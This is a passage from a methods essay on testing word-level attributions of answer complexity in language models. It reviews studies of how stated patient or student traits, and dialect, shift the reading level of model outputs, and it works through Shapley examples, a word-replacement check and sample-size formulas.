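GPT-5.1 got all four steps right for only 5% of the questions. In its last step, from postdoctoral to senior researcher, jargon rose for only 28% of them. If this also happened with separate prompts, a correct attribution would usually give "senior" a negative score for jargon, although most people would expect a positive one. Each model wrote only one set of versions per question, so chance probably explains some of the reversed steps, but it would not make GPT-5.1 get the last step wrong for 72% of the questions.

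Answer length was again the most reliable difference, rising at all four steps for 77% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model. An attribution could therefore give "researcher" a large score because that word made the answer longer, even if the vocabulary hardly changed. This is another reason to attribute the number of words separately.

### A patient's education

Stating a reader's education can have a much larger effect. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to play a physician telling a patient about a diagnosis in a short speech. They wrote 156 prompts from one template, varying the patient's age, gender, region, education and illness.

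Claude's speeches averaged grade 6.8 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula when the patient had a high-school diploma or less, and 12.1 when the patient had a medical degree. GPT-4o's average changed less, from 8.3 to 11.2.

Age could explain part of this difference, because all the children in the prompts had the lowest level of education. Twelve of the 60 prompts at that level described a child of 8 or 12. If Claude's speeches to those children averaged grade 4, its speeches to adults with the same education would average grade 7.5, still 4.6 grades below its speeches to patients with medical degrees.

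Region and gender made little difference for either model. If an attribution of the average grade gave large scores to "European" or "female" in these prompts, we would therefore have good reason to doubt it.

### Income, disability and schooling in a student's profile

A medical degree is strong evidence of what a patient can understand. In *Language, Caste, and Context*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested details that reveal much less about a reader's knowledge, such as family income. They added disability in a March 2026 revision, renamed *Compounding Disadvantage*.

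The profiles described 100 Indian and 100 American engineering students. Each gave the student's income, gender, disability, location and type of college. The Indian profiles also gave caste, school board and language of schooling, and the American ones gave race and type of school. A typical Indian profile described a low-income man from a city who went to an English-medium school and studies at an Indian Institute of Technology, one of the country's most selective colleges.

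GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B then explained problems to each student. The problems included 21 from school mathematics and 50 from the entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The prompt asked for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level", which invited the model to use the profile. The researchers calculated each explanation's reading grade level by averaging its Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog and Coleman-Liau scores.

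The table shows some of the differences that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the grades.

| Comparison | Model and problems | Average grades | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income, American | Qwen, entrance exam | 12.86 and 11.28 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| High or low income, Indian | Qwen, entrance exam | 12.57 and 11.22 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
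| High or low income, Indian | GPT-4o, school maths | 9.15 and 8.46 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Ivy League or other private college | Qwen, entrance exam | 12.49 and 11.66 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Able-bodied or disabled, American | GPT-4o-mini, school maths | 11.05 and 9.74 | 1.31 | 0.29 |
| English or Hindi/regional schooling | Qwen, entrance exam | 12.12 and 11.49 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Able-bodied or disabled, American | GPT-OSS, school maths | 8.39 and 8.73 | −0.34 | −0.20 |

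Income had the most consistent effect. Disability lowered the grade for both GPT-4o models but raised it for GPT-OSS, so the same word should get scores with opposite signs in different models. The paper lists the language of schooling among the three largest effects, but its results for generated explanations show a significant difference only for Qwen and GPT-OSS.

The first version of the paper emphasised caste and historically Black colleges. It reported that models choosing from ready-made explanations picked easier ones for students at those colleges than for students at any other type of American college. The revised version reports no caste or race effect after correction for multiple tests. This correction matters because the researchers made 925 comparisons, and about 46 would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if no detail had any effect. After correction, 146 comparisons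 remained significant.

The full results are more mixed than either version's summary. The 146 include a few caste differences for GPT-4o and Qwen and several racial differences for Qwen. The caste differences don't follow the social hierarchy. For example, GPT-4o wrote harder mathematics explanations for students from the Other Backward Classes, an officially disadvantaged group, than for students from the general category (grade 9.08 versus 8.74). Students at historically Black colleges didn't always get the simplest explanations either. Qwen's entrance-exam explanations averaged 12.19 for them, compared with 11.66 for students at other private colleges and 11.36 for students at community colleges.

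The comparisons between colleges are not very reliable in any case. Of the 100 American profiles, 66 were at Ivy League universities, nine at historically Black colleges and six at other private colleges. A group of six can easily differ from the rest in income or disability as well as college type. The statistical tests also treated every explanation as independent, although each profile produced dozens, so small groups look more informative than they are. The income comparisons are more reliable because each level has at least 25 profiles.

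The researchers also cut off explanations at 512 tokens, so the grade of a long explanation covers only its beginning. The explanations contained mathematics, which readability formulas handle badly because a series of equations without full stops can count as one very long sentence. Individual explanations scored from grade 1 to grade 32. A detail that made a model write more equations could therefore change the grade without making the language harder.

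### Dividing the grade among the details

Gupta and colleagues also used SHAP, which takes a function that predicts the grade from the details in the profile and gives each detail a share of every prediction. Of the published analyses, this comes closest to identifying which parts of a prompt made a response complex. It needs only the profiles and the graded explanations, so it works for closed models like GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, high income and the absence of a disability had the largest shares.

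We can do a small version of this calculation by hand. In a separate experiment with Indian profiles, GPT-4o-mini's explanations had these average grades:

| | No disability | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 11.33 | 10.70 |
| Low income | 10.65 | 9.87 |

Low income reduced the grade by 0.68 for students without a disability and by 0.83 for students with one. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.76. Disability reduced the grade by 0.63 at high income and by 0.78 at low income, so its Shapley value is 0.70 after rounding. The two Shapley values add up to 1.46 grades, the whole difference between the top left and bottom right of the table.

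These numbers fit simple addition quite well, although the paper concludes that disadvantages compound rather than simply add up. The two separate effects, 0.68 and 0.63, add up to 1.31, and the remaining 0.15 of the combined effect is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17. The gap of 14.2 grades between the most privileged and most marginalised students, given in one of the paper's captions, probably reflects extreme individual explanations.

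This gives us a test for integrated gradients. If the baseline prompt describes a high-income student without a disability, the words for low income and disability should score about −0.76 and −0.70. Scores of −1.40 and −0.06 would pass the completeness check because their total is right, but they would divide that total wrongly. Outsiders could run this test by repeating the experiment on the open-weight models Qwen or GPT-OSS and computing the attributions.

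The SHAP results for caste show how such an analysis can mislead. SHAP gave membership in the Scheduled Castes, the group once called untouchable, a negative share of the predicted grade, although direct comparisons with the general category found no significant difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that caste may act indirectly, through college and income. That happens in Indian society but can't happen in this experiment, because the researchers wrote caste, college and income into each profile separately. The negative share could instead come from chance, an interaction between profile details, or correlations in the sample. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that Shapley values computed by filling in missing inputs with averages can give credit to an input that has no effect.

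We can also infer little from a result for one model about how another will respond to an individual prompt. When the models chose the most suitable of five ready-made explanations for each student, their choices barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average for each pair of models was between −0.01 and 0.11.

### When the cause is a way of writing

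In all these experiments, a few identifiable words specified the audience. Real users often reveal who they are through the way they write, so single words may be a poor unit for attribution.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of indicating a user's race in requests for medical, legal and salary advice: stating it outright, giving the user a typical first name, adding an earlier conversation, and rewriting the request in African American English. For example, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

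These cues changed the reading level of the prompts as well as the apparent race of the user. The type of cue explained 45% of the variation in the prompts' Flesch-Kincaid grades. Earlier conversations made the prompt longer and raised its grade, while the dialect lowered the grade.

The form of the cue also mattered more than the race it indicated. The researchers measured how each cue changed the models' answers compared with the same request without a cue. These changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and white users when the type of cue was the same, and 0.66 between different types of cue for users of the same race.

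The way a user writes can affect a model's answer even if the model doesn't associate it with a group. OLMo2 7B, one of the three models tested, never identified a user as Black when prompted to guess from the dialect, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice.

The reading level of the prompt predicted the advice for every model and topic. With each extra grade of reading level, the chance of a "yes" to a medical or legal question changed by between 0.2 and 3.7 percentage points, up for some models and down for others. This doesn't prove that reading level caused the change, because reading level varied with length, dialect and topic. The models also answered only with "yes", "no" or a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether a complex prompt leads to a complex answer.

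It does show why attributing an effect to single words could fail. Suppose a user writes formally, and 20 formal words each raise the average grade of the answer by 0.1. Together they raise it by two grades, but a single topic word like "wavelength" with a score of 0.5 would rank above all of them. Someone who looked only at the top of the list would conclude that the topic made the answer hard.

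Adding up the scores of all 20 words would reveal the effect if we knew which words to add. Rewriting the whole prompt is an easier and more direct way to test style. We could write four versions of a prompt, formal and informal, each with and without a stated audience, and compare the average grades of the answers. This would separate the effects of style and audience and show whether they interact. The four versions should ask for the same information, and ideally someone would check that they do before we generate any answers.

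### How to check an attribution

The same kind of experiment can test an integrated gradients result. It resembles a comprehensiveness test, except that we grade new answers from the model instead of measuring the probability of its original answer.

1. Before computing any scores, choose the measure of difficulty, the number of words to replace and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Compute the attributions and rank the words from the most positive score to the most negative.
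3. Replace the top few words with neutral ones that keep the sentence grammatical, such as "reader" for "physicist".
4. Sample many answers to the original prompt and to the edited one, using the same settings, and compare the average grades.
5. Replace the same number of randomly chosen words in the same way, and repeat this with many different random choices.
6. Do the same for the words with the most negative scores.

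If the scores are right, the average grade should fall in step 4 and rise in step 6, and both changes should be larger than those from random replacements.

Someone who hasn't seen the scores should choose the neutral words, because a person who has seen them might unconsciously pick a very plain replacement for a word with a high score. Trying two or three replacements for each word also helps.

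Replacing "the" or "of" rarely changes an answer, so a method could beat random replacements just by picking nouns. To make the comparison fair, each random set of words should have the same parts of speech as the top set. If the top words are a noun and an adjective, each random set should also be a noun and an adjective. With 19 random sets, if the scores contained no information, the top set would produce the largest drop in grade about once in 20 times, which corresponds to the usual 5% level.

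A more demanding test would compare integrated gradients with the words that a person or a language model picks after reading the prompt. In most of these studies' prompts, anyone could guess that "medical degree" matters. Integrated gradients is worth the extra computation only if it finds words that people would miss or ranks the important words more accurately.

The size of the change in the answer is harder to interpret than its direction. If two words in the prompt are redundant, such as "simply" and "child", replacing only one may change nothing even if their attribution scores are right. Replacing the words separately and together distinguishes redundancy from a bad attribution.

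### How many answers to sample

Suppose we want to detect a change of δ grades, and answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of σ grades. The number of answers we need for each version of the prompt is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change that really exists. To detect half a grade when σ is 1.5, we need

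n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.25 ≈ 141

That is 141 answers to the original prompt and 141 to the edited one. The number depends heavily on both quantities:

| Standard deviation of answers | To detect 0.25 grades | To detect 0.5 grades | To detect 1 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 251 | 63 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 564 | 141 | 35 |
| 2.0 | 1,004 | 251 | 63 |
| 3.0 | 2,258 | 564 | 141 |

The standard deviation of 1.5 is only an assumption. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the grades from one model on one set of problems had standard deviations of 1.6 to 4.4. Those grades cover different problems and profiles, so repeated answers to a single prompt should vary less. Sampling about 30 answers first and measuring their standard deviation is safer than assuming a value. An estimate from 30 answers is typically off by about 13%, which changes the required sample size by about a quarter.

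In the formal prompt, where 20 words each add 0.1 grades, detecting the effect of one word would take about 3,500 answers per version. Rewriting all 20 words changes the grade by two, which would take only about ten answers per version to detect.

Most of the answers we need are for the random replacements. We need about 3,000 answers for 21 versions of the prompt, which are the original, one with the top words replaced, and 19 with randomly chosen words replaced. This is still fewer than the 5,000 answers it can take to compute integrated gradients on the average grade.

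Testing every word separately requires a stricter threshold. If we test 20 words at the 5% level, we should expect one false alarm even if none of them has an effect. Dividing the 5% by 20 prevents this, but we then need about 270 answers per version instead of 141.

All of these numbers apply to a single prompt. To find out whether integrated gradients works in general, it is better to use many prompts with fewer answers each. For example, we could test 50 prompts with ten answers to each original and ten to each edited version. This would take 1,000 answers, not counting those for the random replacements. If the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of one grade, the average effect would have a standard error of about 0.17 grades, which is about as precise as 141 answers per version for one prompt.
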